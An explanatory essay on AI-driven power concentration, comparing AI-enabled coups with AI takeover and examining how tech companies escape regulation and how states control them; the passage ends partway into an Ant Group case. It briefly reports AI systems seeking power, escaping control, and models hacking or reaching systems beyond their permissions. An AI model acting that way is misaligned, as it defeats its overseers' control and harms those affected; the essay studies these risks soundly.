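# Concentrated power in technology companies, and its merger with authoritarian states, as an AI risk

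## What the threat model claims

AI-driven power concentration is the possibility that advanced AI will let a few people, in companies or governments, gain power that nobody else can check or take back. Researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI list it alongside engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Unlike an escape from human control, it does not require a malfunction, because an AI system could do catastrophic harm while following its owners' instructions exactly if the owners are few and nobody can stop them.

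A few companies currently own the most advanced AI and the hardware it depends on. *Frontier AI companies*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models of their time. Training and running these models takes enormous computing power from data centres full of specialised chips, and few firms supply it. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. It also reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Anyone who wanted to control advanced AI would have to win over, or take over, a handful of firms.

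*Alignment* means that an AI system reliably does what the people responsible for it intend, and misalignment is its absence. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act against the will of everyone responsible for them and nobody can correct them. Most of the literature on catastrophic AI risk is about loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several accounts of it, including Joe Carlsmith's argument that highly capable systems that plan and understand their own strategic position might seek power to reach their goals.

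*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the *AI-enabled coup*, in which a small group seizes power by relying on AI systems instead of human supporters. In a post introducing the report, Davidson and colleagues compare this with an AI takeover. Both begin when humanity develops superhuman AI. In a takeover, the AI is misaligned and seizes power for itself, whereas in a coup it seizes power for the small group that controls it. Solving alignment would prevent the takeover but would not, on its own, prevent the coup, and it would give the plotters a more dependable tool.

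### Actor, means, steps, obstacles, harm

The term "threat model" comes from computer security. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *threat modeling* as a kind of risk assessment that examines both the attack and the defence of a system or a piece of data. AI developers have adopted the idea. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), considers how "different threat actors could leverage frontier AI" to cause a catastrophe, and whether any barriers would remain. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) goes further and recommends breaking the path from a model's capability to real-world harm into separate steps, because capability tests alone miss how attackers behave and whom they target. A threat model therefore specifies who could cause harm, by what means and steps, what obstacles they would have to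 overcome, and what harm would result.

Worries about big technology companies often fall short of a threat model because they stop at the companies' size. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration does not by itself establish a catastrophe, and that a threat model must also explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail.

In this threat model, the leaders of a frontier AI company, the rulers of a state, or some of each gain power by using AI workers they don't have to persuade. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. Whoever leads an undertaking of that size has to convince many people that it is good, or at least tolerable. If AI does the work, that need shrinks, most of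 all for whoever has the best systems.

Stead and Hobbs describe three steps, in which an actor acquires power through AI, uses it to disempower a majority of people, and then entrenches the result. Acquisition can be slow, as when one company's lead compounds over years. It can be fast, through an *intelligence explosion*, the very rapid progress that would follow if AI systems did the research that improves AI. It can also be instant, if someone hacks the systems or seizes them by force. Disempowerment might take the form of a coup, mass surveillance, the collapse of wages, or control over what people read and believe. Entrenchment is the step with the fewest precedents, because rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, all of whom could desert them. If AI systems do the fighting, administration and production, rulers no longer depend on those people.

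A lot stands in the way of seizing power like this. People who hold power today will fight to keep it, as 80,000 Hours concedes. Mature democracies almost never suffer coups. Rivals may catch up before a lead turns into dominance, and would-be plotters may fear that the AI would turn on them. Unlike a ruler, a company also has to contend with its own government, which can see it growing too strong and has the means to stop it. Largely for that reason, the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, assigns most of the risk to routes that involve a head of government.

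If the obstacles fail, the harm is that nearly everyone loses any say over the decisions that shape their lives, with nothing to restrain the rulers and little prospect of removing them. Unrestrained rulers vary in what they do. 80,000 Hours cites the Khmer Rouge, who, without computers, murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979.

Power concentration is an awkward fit for a threat model, though, because "threat modelling" implies a threat actor, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out, and some AI risks have no clear one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies power concentration as a systemic risk, which arises from many actors' choices without anyone intending it, rather than as deliberate misuse. Rose Hadshar, one of the researchers behind the coup report, described roughly this kind of case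 in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Elections continue, and voters grow rich and pick whichever candidate offers them the most, while a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. Nobody in this scenario has to plan the end of democracy. It has actors, means and steps, so it can still be written as a threat model, but an investigator looking for a conspiracy might find only firms seeking profit and officials seeking an edge over a rival country.

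### What counts as power

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that a person in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Stead and Hobbs adapt this to cover organisations as well as people, defining power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants even when others resist. Under this definition, power can come from any source, including money, votes, weapons and control over information.

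Weber's definition of power is very broad, so he distinguished a narrower concept, authority, which exists where a particular group will probably obey a particular command. A monopolist who can dictate terms to customers has power but, for Weber, no authority over them. In his example, a big bank that can push smaller banks into a cartel still has only influence. It gains authority when the smaller banks carry out its orders because they come from the bank, whatever their content, and it supervises the results. Weber added that the transition from influence to authority is gradual, with many stages between owing money and debt slavery.

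The figures on chips and data centres show that a few firms could dictate terms of exchange, but not that Nvidia controls any government ministry. An argument that market share leads to political domination has to explain the steps between them.

Weber wrote that ruling a large number of people normally requires a staff who will reliably execute commands, and that a staff held together only by pay is unstable. Rulers therefore cultivate a belief in their right to rule, at least among the people who work for them. Their dependence on that belief restrains them, though sometimes only weakly, and AI might remove this restraint.

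*Power concentration* means that a few people hold power that others cannot check or take back. Supreme court judges are few and their rulings bind millions, but they don't meet this definition because a legislature can rewrite the statute and the judges cannot appoint their own successors. By the same definition, power in the world today is unequal but not fully concentrated. 80,000 Hours notes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but also that over two billion live in electoral democracies and that no company earns as much as 1% of world output. Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for a far greater concentration, in which one actor or a small group severely disempowers most people and the resulting order sustains itself against any challenge.

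### Three arrangements that look alike

People who warn about "Big Tech and government" may mean several different situations. For each one, it helps to ask which party could end the relationship without serious harm to itself.

**A company could become too powerful for the state to regulate.** Suppose a company's models begin to do AI research as well as its human staff do, a few months before any rival's. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains that a few months could be enough because when AI speeds up AI research, the same lead in time becomes a much larger lead in capability. Soon only the company's AI can adequately defend against attacks that use it, and the police and the army depend on it. Parliament drafts a law that would let inspectors in, and the company declines to cooperate. The company could do without the state, but the defence ministry has no other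 supplier, so the ministry asks parliament to drop the bill. Cotra's scenario does not require misaligned AI.

**The state may instead command its companies.** In an *authoritarian state*, elections, courts and a free press cannot in practice remove or restrain the rulers. Suppose the president of such a state orders the heads of its two AI firms to make every model in the police and the tax office follow the presidential palace, whatever the courts decide. One of them objects, and within a week has been arrested and replaced as chief executive. Both firms remain rich, and their owners may go on making money for decades, but in Weber's terms the state's relationship to them is plain authority.

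**A fusion of the two.** *Fusion* is a lasting merger of interests between a state and companies, in which each relies on the other to keep its power. 80,000 Hours gives an invented example in which the US government, afraid of losing to China, places all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives in 2029. The leading firm, "Apex AI", takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the country's AI computing power, the council's economic models forecast that blocking it would cause a collapse, and the proposal fails. The government needs the firm's taxes and technology, and the firm needs the government's protection, so neither can leave. The arrangement need not stay balanced.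 By 2035 in the same story, the executives could take over the council outright but see no reason to.

Fusion is easy to confuse with *state capture*, in which private interests shape a state's laws and decisions for their own benefit. The classic account is *Seize the state, seize the day*, a World Bank paper from 2000 by Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann on countries moving from communism to markets. It describes how some firms there shaped the rules to their own advantage, doing great harm to everyone else. In that account, influence runs from business to politics. The NYU Center on International Cooperation (2021) argues that the roles were less clear-cut, citing the anthropologist Janine Wedel's work on Russians who moved back and forth between public office and private business, wherever the advantages were greater. Scholars have since widened the concept, and *State Capture Matters* reports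 that many now count state officials among the possible captors. This brings state capture closer to fusion, but the two still differ in that a captor takes favours from a state that would be better off without it, while the rulers in a fusion would lose their own hold on power if the companies left.

The distinction has practical consequences. A stronger regulator is an obvious answer to the ungovernable company and a gift to the commanding state.

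### Who makes the argument, and what they fear

Experts often rate concentrated corporate power and its merger with authoritarian states as a single risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgments of 272 experts, defines "power centralization" as a concentration of power and resources that leads to unfairly shared benefits and more inequality. An economist worried about monopoly profits and a researcher worried about permanent dictatorship could give that item the same score for different reasons. The concern draws on at least three traditions.

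Competition (antitrust) law deals with firms that face too few rivals. The usual concern is high prices, but an older school of thought is also concerned that dominant firms turn their profits into political influence. The legal scholar Ganesh Sitaraman (2026) belongs to this school. In *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy*, he argues that concentrated wealth threatens constitutional democracy from within. He describes the June 2026 summit of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, where Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sat on either side of President Trump. The seating is good evidence of the two men's standing but weaker evidence of their power, since an invitation to lunch with a president does not show that they can overrule him.

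Democratic theorists are mainly concerned with the loss of accountability, which occurs even if prices fall and the people in charge are kind. In *A New Economy?*, Kate Jackson (2026) contrasts post-war conglomerates, which professional managers administered, with companies such as Meta, Tesla and OpenAI, which she says are "ruled", sometimes arbitrarily. Her list also includes Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder went to prison for fraud, so personal rule does not put a firm beyond the reach of the law. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) extends the concern beyond the firm to the damage that concentrated control of AI could do to democratic processes.

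Catastrophic-risk researchers fear that concentrated power could become permanent. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. They count both extinction and a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential risks.

Part of the argument that concentrated power would be permanent is arithmetic. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that if growth is faster than exponential, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger over time, even when everyone is on the same growth path. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country that starts 10% ahead of an equally fast-growing rival stays 10% ahead. If instead output after *t* years is proportional to 1/(10 − *t*), a curve whose growth rate keeps rising, and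 a rival follows the same curve one year behind, the leader again starts 10% ahead but is twice the rival's size after nine years and three times its size six months later. No real economy could follow this curve to year ten, when output becomes infinite, so the lasting advantage depends on how long the faster-than-exponential growth continues and on whether the rival, or the leader's own citizens, can act before it ends.

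## How a technology company escapes regulation

Citizens who want to check a company's power before its lead becomes permanent mostly have to rely on law. The company escapes if legislators write no rule or a weak one, or if nobody manages to enforce it. Most of the ways a company can bring this about are legal, and few are new. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) compares AI companies with the oil and drug companies that have spent heavily on elections and lobbying for decades. A newer factor is that governments depend on a handful of technology firms for things they can't easily buy elsewhere.

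### What the state cannot do without

*Structural power* is influence that a company has without lobbying, because the state needs its investment, services or technology. The political scientist Charles Lindblom set out the idea in *Politics and Markets* (1977). He argued that voters judge a government by jobs and growth, but in a market economy private managers decide how much to invest and whom to hire. A government can forbid a firm to do something, but it can't order the firm to build a factory, so it has to offer inducements. In *The Market as Prison* (1982), Lindblom described how managers who expect a policy to lower profits invest less, even without coordinating, which raises unemployment and hurts the government. An official who foresees this may drop a proposal before anyone lobbies against it.

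Structural power is therefore hard to prove, because a rule that nobody drafted leaves little evidence. In Lindblom's account, it also belonged to business as a whole, and a single firm had much less of it because a competitor could usually take over its work.

Some technology companies have few or no such competitors. In December 2022 the US Defense Department split a cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which gave it some bargaining power because it could shift work from one to another. The government had fewer alternatives for spacecraft. In June 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel Elon Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that his rocket company, SpaceX, would start decommissioning Dragon, then the only American craft regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. He took back that threat, which would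 also have hurt SpaceX, within hours. Trump did not carry out his threat either. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that the Defense Department and NASA could not do without most of them.

Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen described another source of power in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020). People who use a platform every day tend to side with it against rules that would make it slower or more expensive, so the company already has millions of allies. In July 2015, when New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to cap the number of new ride-hailing cars, Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app that showed customers long waits or no cars at all. De Blasio shelved the cap within about a week. Culpepper and Thelen expected such alliances to weaken when people start to think about the company as citizens rather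 than customers. That took three years in New York, where the city council passed a cap in August 2018, after traffic had worsened and several drivers had killed themselves.

### Starlink and the attack on Sevastopol

The best-known case of a company overruling an army is less clear than it is usually described. After Russia's invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's forces came to rely on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Later that year they sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Near the coast, the drones lost the Starlink connection used to steer them. Ukrainian officials asked Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, to switch the service on there, and he refused.

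Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally said that Musk secretly told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage as Ukrainian drones approached. Isaacson corrected this soon after the first extracts appeared. Coverage around Crimea had already been off, the Ukrainians had not known, and Musk had declined their request to extend it. Musk wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". He later said he would have obeyed an order from the US president, but none came. In either version, one executive decided whether a state at war could carry out an attack. His veto was weaker in the corrected version, because he declined to extend a service rather than cutting off a customer in the middle of a battle.

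Reuters reported in July 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Musk ordered Starlink shut off over parts of southern Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and that troops lost contact with one another. A SpaceX spokesperson called the report inaccurate.

If Musk had a veto over Ukraine's operations, it delayed them more than it stopped them. Sea drones attacked Sevastopol on 29 October 2022, and Ukrainian troops retook the city of Kherson in November. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine, so the service no longer depended on Musk's goodwill alone. But Ukraine still depended on him. In March 2025 Musk wrote that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse" if he turned Starlink off, and then promised that he never would.

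### Election money and lobbying

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on American elections in 2026, mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to the writer Molly White's tracker, cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). They spent most of it before November, as *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) notes.

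The money came from two networks with opposing aims. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, favours light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Its big donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of it was spent on elections.

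Much of the spending went to one race, a Democratic primary for Congress in June. One candidate was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's analysis of federal filings gives a slightly lower total, $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the networks spent on all primaries. Bores lost, but Leading the Future, which had spent less, only partly got the result it wanted, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

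After that the networks grew cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

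The larger published figures combine AI and cryptocurrency money. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine defeats in the first twelve competitive races called, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Much of the losing money came from the crypto industry, including most of what it spent on a single Senate race in Ohio.

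A super PAC can be useful without winning many races if legislators are afraid of becoming its next target, so its managers have a reason to make it look invincible. A spokesman for Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC, told a newsletter that it had a 92% success rate. White examined that figure in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) and found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. White thinks the defeats have significantly reduced crypto's influence over Congress. The same is probably true of AI, though Leading the Future, an AI super PAC, still has just over $20 million in the bank, and we can't tell from election results how many bills legislators decided not to introduce.

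Race-by-race totals also leave out some of the money. Campaign Legal Center estimates that AI developers and leading individuals have given over $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

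Ordinary lobbying costs much less. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent a record $2.22 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. Their combined spending was less than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Google spent about $6.5 million in the same months, about the same as in earlier years. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, as Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that AI lobbying rose that quarter amid bipartisan criticism and the prospect of tighter regulation. Companies lobby most when they feel threatened, so their spending is a poor measure of their influence.

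### Staff, knowledge and speed

Matt Clifford was the public face of Britain's "Sovereign AI" strategy, a plan to build up British companies in a market that American ones dominate. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs. *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* (Darling, 2026) complains that British startups will now compete for public contracts against a man with every important official's phone number. Clifford also chaired ARIA, a public agency with £800 million to fund promising research. He first planned to stay on as chair and recuse himself from matters involving Anthropic. After heavy criticism, he said he would step down but remain interim chair for six months. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who had hired him, was already advising Anthropic. In the United States, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to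 the administration, went to OpenAI. Fortune reported in November that OpenAI had also hired Dan Driscoll, the former Army Secretary, two months after he resigned from the Pentagon.

These moves give companies people who know how officials think and whom to call. The prospect of such a job may also affect officials who are still in office. However, none of the moves shows that a company got a decision changed.

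Regulators know little about the models they are supposed to oversee. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to disclose the model's size, hardware, data or training method. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) gives this as an example of how closed models hamper oversight. Disclosure alone would not be enough, because there is no agreed way to measure the dangers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a federal framework for relying on tests, including tests for loss of control and for help with biological weapons, when no agreed tests exist. The framework leaves CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to develop them later with the companies it would be testing.

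Insiders may know about a problem long before outsiders do. In September 2026 The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Even when the government and the companies reach an understanding, outsiders may not get to read it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a voluntary framework that came out of a White House meeting with the leading AI companies in August 2026.

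Legislation is also slow. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Four years later, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before passing it. In November 2025, before the Act's rules for high-risk systems had taken effect, the Commission proposed delaying them by up to sixteen months.

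### Threatening to leave

Singh and Reuel argue that a country that depends on technology firms may hesitate to regulate them, because the firms can threaten to relocate. Their example is Singapore, where the technology industry produced 17.7% of GDP in 2024. Companies more often threaten to withhold a product, and the success of this threat seems to depend on the size of the market.

Canada passed a law in June 2023 that required large platforms to pay news publishers. Meta responded in August by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram there. Google kept news on its platform, but only after negotiating a fixed payment of C$100 million a year. In early 2022, Meta warned investors that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe if it could not send users' data to the United States. The Irish data regulator fined it €1.2 billion over those transfers in May 2023, but Meta kept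 both services in Europe. That month Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave.

### The accord of 29 September 2026

A government can also decide to leave the companies alone. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which their models got into systems they were not supposed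 to reach.

The text fits on one page. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
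- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text leaves open the possibility of eventually turning the measures into law.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though the practices it describes are reasonable and outside audits would be an improvement for any company that lacks them. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Zuckerberg said the auditors will report to company boards (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*). If an auditor found something alarming, the accord would not oblige the directors to tell anyone else. Trump said he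 was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the job done.

Since the accord leaves so much to boards, it matters who chooses the directors. Anthropic set out its arrangement when it filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and Fortune described it that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold that share through a holding company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing the vote. Their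 control ends once fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though an amendment could change it.

Public shareholders could therefore own most of Anthropic and still lose almost any vote that the founders cared about. This protects both costly safety decisions and reckless ones from investors who object. Anthropic has to obey the same laws as before, so regulators lose no power, but if they fail, investors are in no position to step in.

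### Whether states still win

The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) that the largest technology companies had begun to rival states. Daniel Drezner replied in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing* (2022) that states were winning nearly everywhere. China's government would rather have let TikTok shut down than see it sold to an American firm. Washington restricted chip exports to China although this hurt American companies. Musk, who had just bought Twitter, had little choice but to accept EU law. Drezner warned against underestimating "the structural dependence of capital on the state", the reverse of the dependence Marxists describe. Joel Mathis had already argued in The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* that governments can limit technology companies or break them up, and that so far companies cannot do the same to governments.

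Some of this evidence now looks weak. Drezner also cited the collapse of Meta's share price, which later rose to several times its low. An authoritarian state's control over its firms is also little guide to what a democracy can do. But the central point still holds, because data centres need chips, land and electricity, and a state can withhold all of these. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 showed how hard a government can press even a company whose models it uses.

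States have done less to regulate technology companies than their powers allow. The EU's main instruments are the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how dominant platforms treat rivals and users, and the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and transparency. American authorities have mostly sued under much older antitrust law.

| Case | Began | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department v. Google (search) | October 2020 | Judge found an illegal monopoly in August 2024; in September 2025 he refused to order the sale of the Chrome browser, but restricted exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some data |
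| US Federal Trade Commission v. Meta | December 2020 | Meta won in November 2025 and kept Instagram and WhatsApp |
| US Justice Department v. Google (advertising technology) | January 2023 | Judge found illegal monopolies in April 2025 |
| EU v. X (Digital Services Act) | December 2023 | €120 million fine in December 2025 |
| EU v. Apple (Digital Markets Act) | March 2024 | €500 million fine in April 2025 |
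| EU v. Meta (Digital Markets Act) | March 2024 | €200 million fine in April 2025 |

None of these cases had broken up a company by the end of 2025. The last dominant American technology company to be broken up was AT&T, in 1984. In the Google search and Meta cases, the market changed during the litigation. Judge Amit Mehta cited competition from generative AI when he declined to order the sale of Chrome, and Judge James Boasberg found that Meta, whatever its past position, now had to compete with TikTok. Apple's fine was less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. However, the EU did get some visible changes. Apple had to allow rival app stores on European iPhones in 2024, and it changed the iPhone's charging port worldwide after an EU law required a common charger.

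Technology companies do not escape rules about things that an inspector can see or a customs officer can stop, such as a charging socket, a shipment of chips or a data centre that needs planning permission. They don't escape fines either, though they can afford them. They have been far better at avoiding breakups and binding limits on what they build in their own laboratories. Even in the laboratory, they have not escaped regulation entirely. A California law of September 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the EU's AI Act as passed in 2024 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover on providers of general-purpose models.

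Drezner's argument applies to companies that need the state and can't act faster than it can respond, which includes every technology company today. It would not apply to the company in Cotra's scenario, which builds a decisive lead in a few months. By comparison, the search case against Google took almost five years to reach a remedy.

Companies can also turn to a stronger state for protection from a weaker one. In June 2025 Canada scrapped a tax on digital services, hours before the first payments were due, because Trump had broken off trade talks over it. In 2022 Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, told Musk that Twitter would "fly by our rules". The EU fined the company in December 2025, and later that month the US government barred Breton from entering the country.

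## How a state takes hold of a technology company

The American government has shielded its technology companies from Canada and the EU, but it can also use its power against those companies. A company can resist some kinds of pressure with little harm to itself, for example by turning down a contract. It cannot refuse others, the most extreme of which is a state takeover of the business. China's rulers have used almost the full range since 2020. The United States long relied on milder kinds of pressure, but since August 2025 it has taken a stake in Intel, blacklisted Anthropic and forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models.

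### Contracts, shares, licences and blacklists

Contracts give a state the mildest form of control over a company. A government that buys a lot can attach conditions to its purchases, but a supplier that dislikes them can sell to someone else.

Subsidies give a state a stronger hold, because a company builds factories counting on money it has not yet received. In August 2025 the chipmaker Intel was still waiting for $5.7 billion in federal grants. On 7 August President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in China. Tan went to the White House four days later, and on 22 August Intel announced that the government would take 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion. Most of that was grant money Intel had already won. Trump said afterwards that Tan had come in wanting to keep his job and ended up giving the country $10 billion.

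The stake gives the government little formal control over Intel. The government has no board seat and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5% cheaply, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. A *golden share*, which carries special veto rights, gives a government more control for less money. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government took one that lets the president veto plant closures.

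Officials can repeatedly grant or refuse a company's licences, because it has to keep applying for new ones. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China in return for export licences, although the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

A government blacklists a company by forbidding others to deal with it. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying the Chinese company Huawei without a licence, and in 2020 it extended the ban to foreign chipmakers that use American tools. Huawei's consumer revenue fell by about half in 2021. The company later recovered with help from Chinese suppliers and the Chinese state, but a company blacklisted by its own government would not have its home state's help.

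### Duties to assist, seats inside the company and seizure

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to assist state intelligence work "in accordance with law". Anyone who obstructs that work risks detention. Lawyers disagree about how much the qualifying phrase limits the duty, but the answer matters less than it would elsewhere because a Chinese company has no independent court in which to challenge a demand.

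Democracies also require companies to help the state, but companies there have fought these demands openly. In 2016 Apple refused a court order to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British customers rather than build a way around it.

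The Chinese state also places its own people inside companies through *special management shares*, its version of the golden share. A state-backed investor typically buys 1% of a subsidiary and receives a board seat and a say over content. The social network Weibo sold such a stake in 2020. In April 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund backed by the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that Alibaba, the e-commerce group, had accepted a similar arrangement in a media subsidiary. These stakes, which were still in place in 2025, are in the Chinese units that run news and video services. ByteDance maintains that the state's stake has no bearing on TikTok abroad.

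Communist Party committees are far more common. The party's constitution calls for a branch wherever three or more members work, and the revised Company Law, in effect since July 2024, still requires companies to provide the "necessary conditions" for party activities. In state-owned firms, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. Committees in private firms have no such formal role, and many spend their time on study sessions and recruitment. But they give the party a permanent channel into the firm, and the committee's secretary is often a senior executive.

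Seizure is rarer, and governments usually stop short of outright confiscation. In 2024 the Dutch parent of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, sold its Russian business to local investors at the discount of at least half that Russia required of departing foreign owners. That year the US Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold the app's American operations. Even seizure can fail when another state protects the company. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. China responded by blocking exports of Nexperia's chips, European carmakers began to run short, and the Dutch suspended the order in November.

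### Ant Group

Ant Group, the payments and lending company that Alibaba's founder Jack Ma controlled, planned to start trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. It expected to raise more than $34 billion, which would have been the largest share offering in history. On 24 October Ma gave a speech in which he accused Chinese banks of having a pawnshop mentality and criticised how regulators supervised finance. Regulators summoned him on 2 November and published draft rules on online lending the same day. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing on 3 November.

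The regulators had a serious reason to intervene. Ant arranged a huge volume of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so banks would have borne most of the losses if borrowers had defaulted. But Ant had lent this way for years, and the timing convinced many observers that the speech had provoked the decision.

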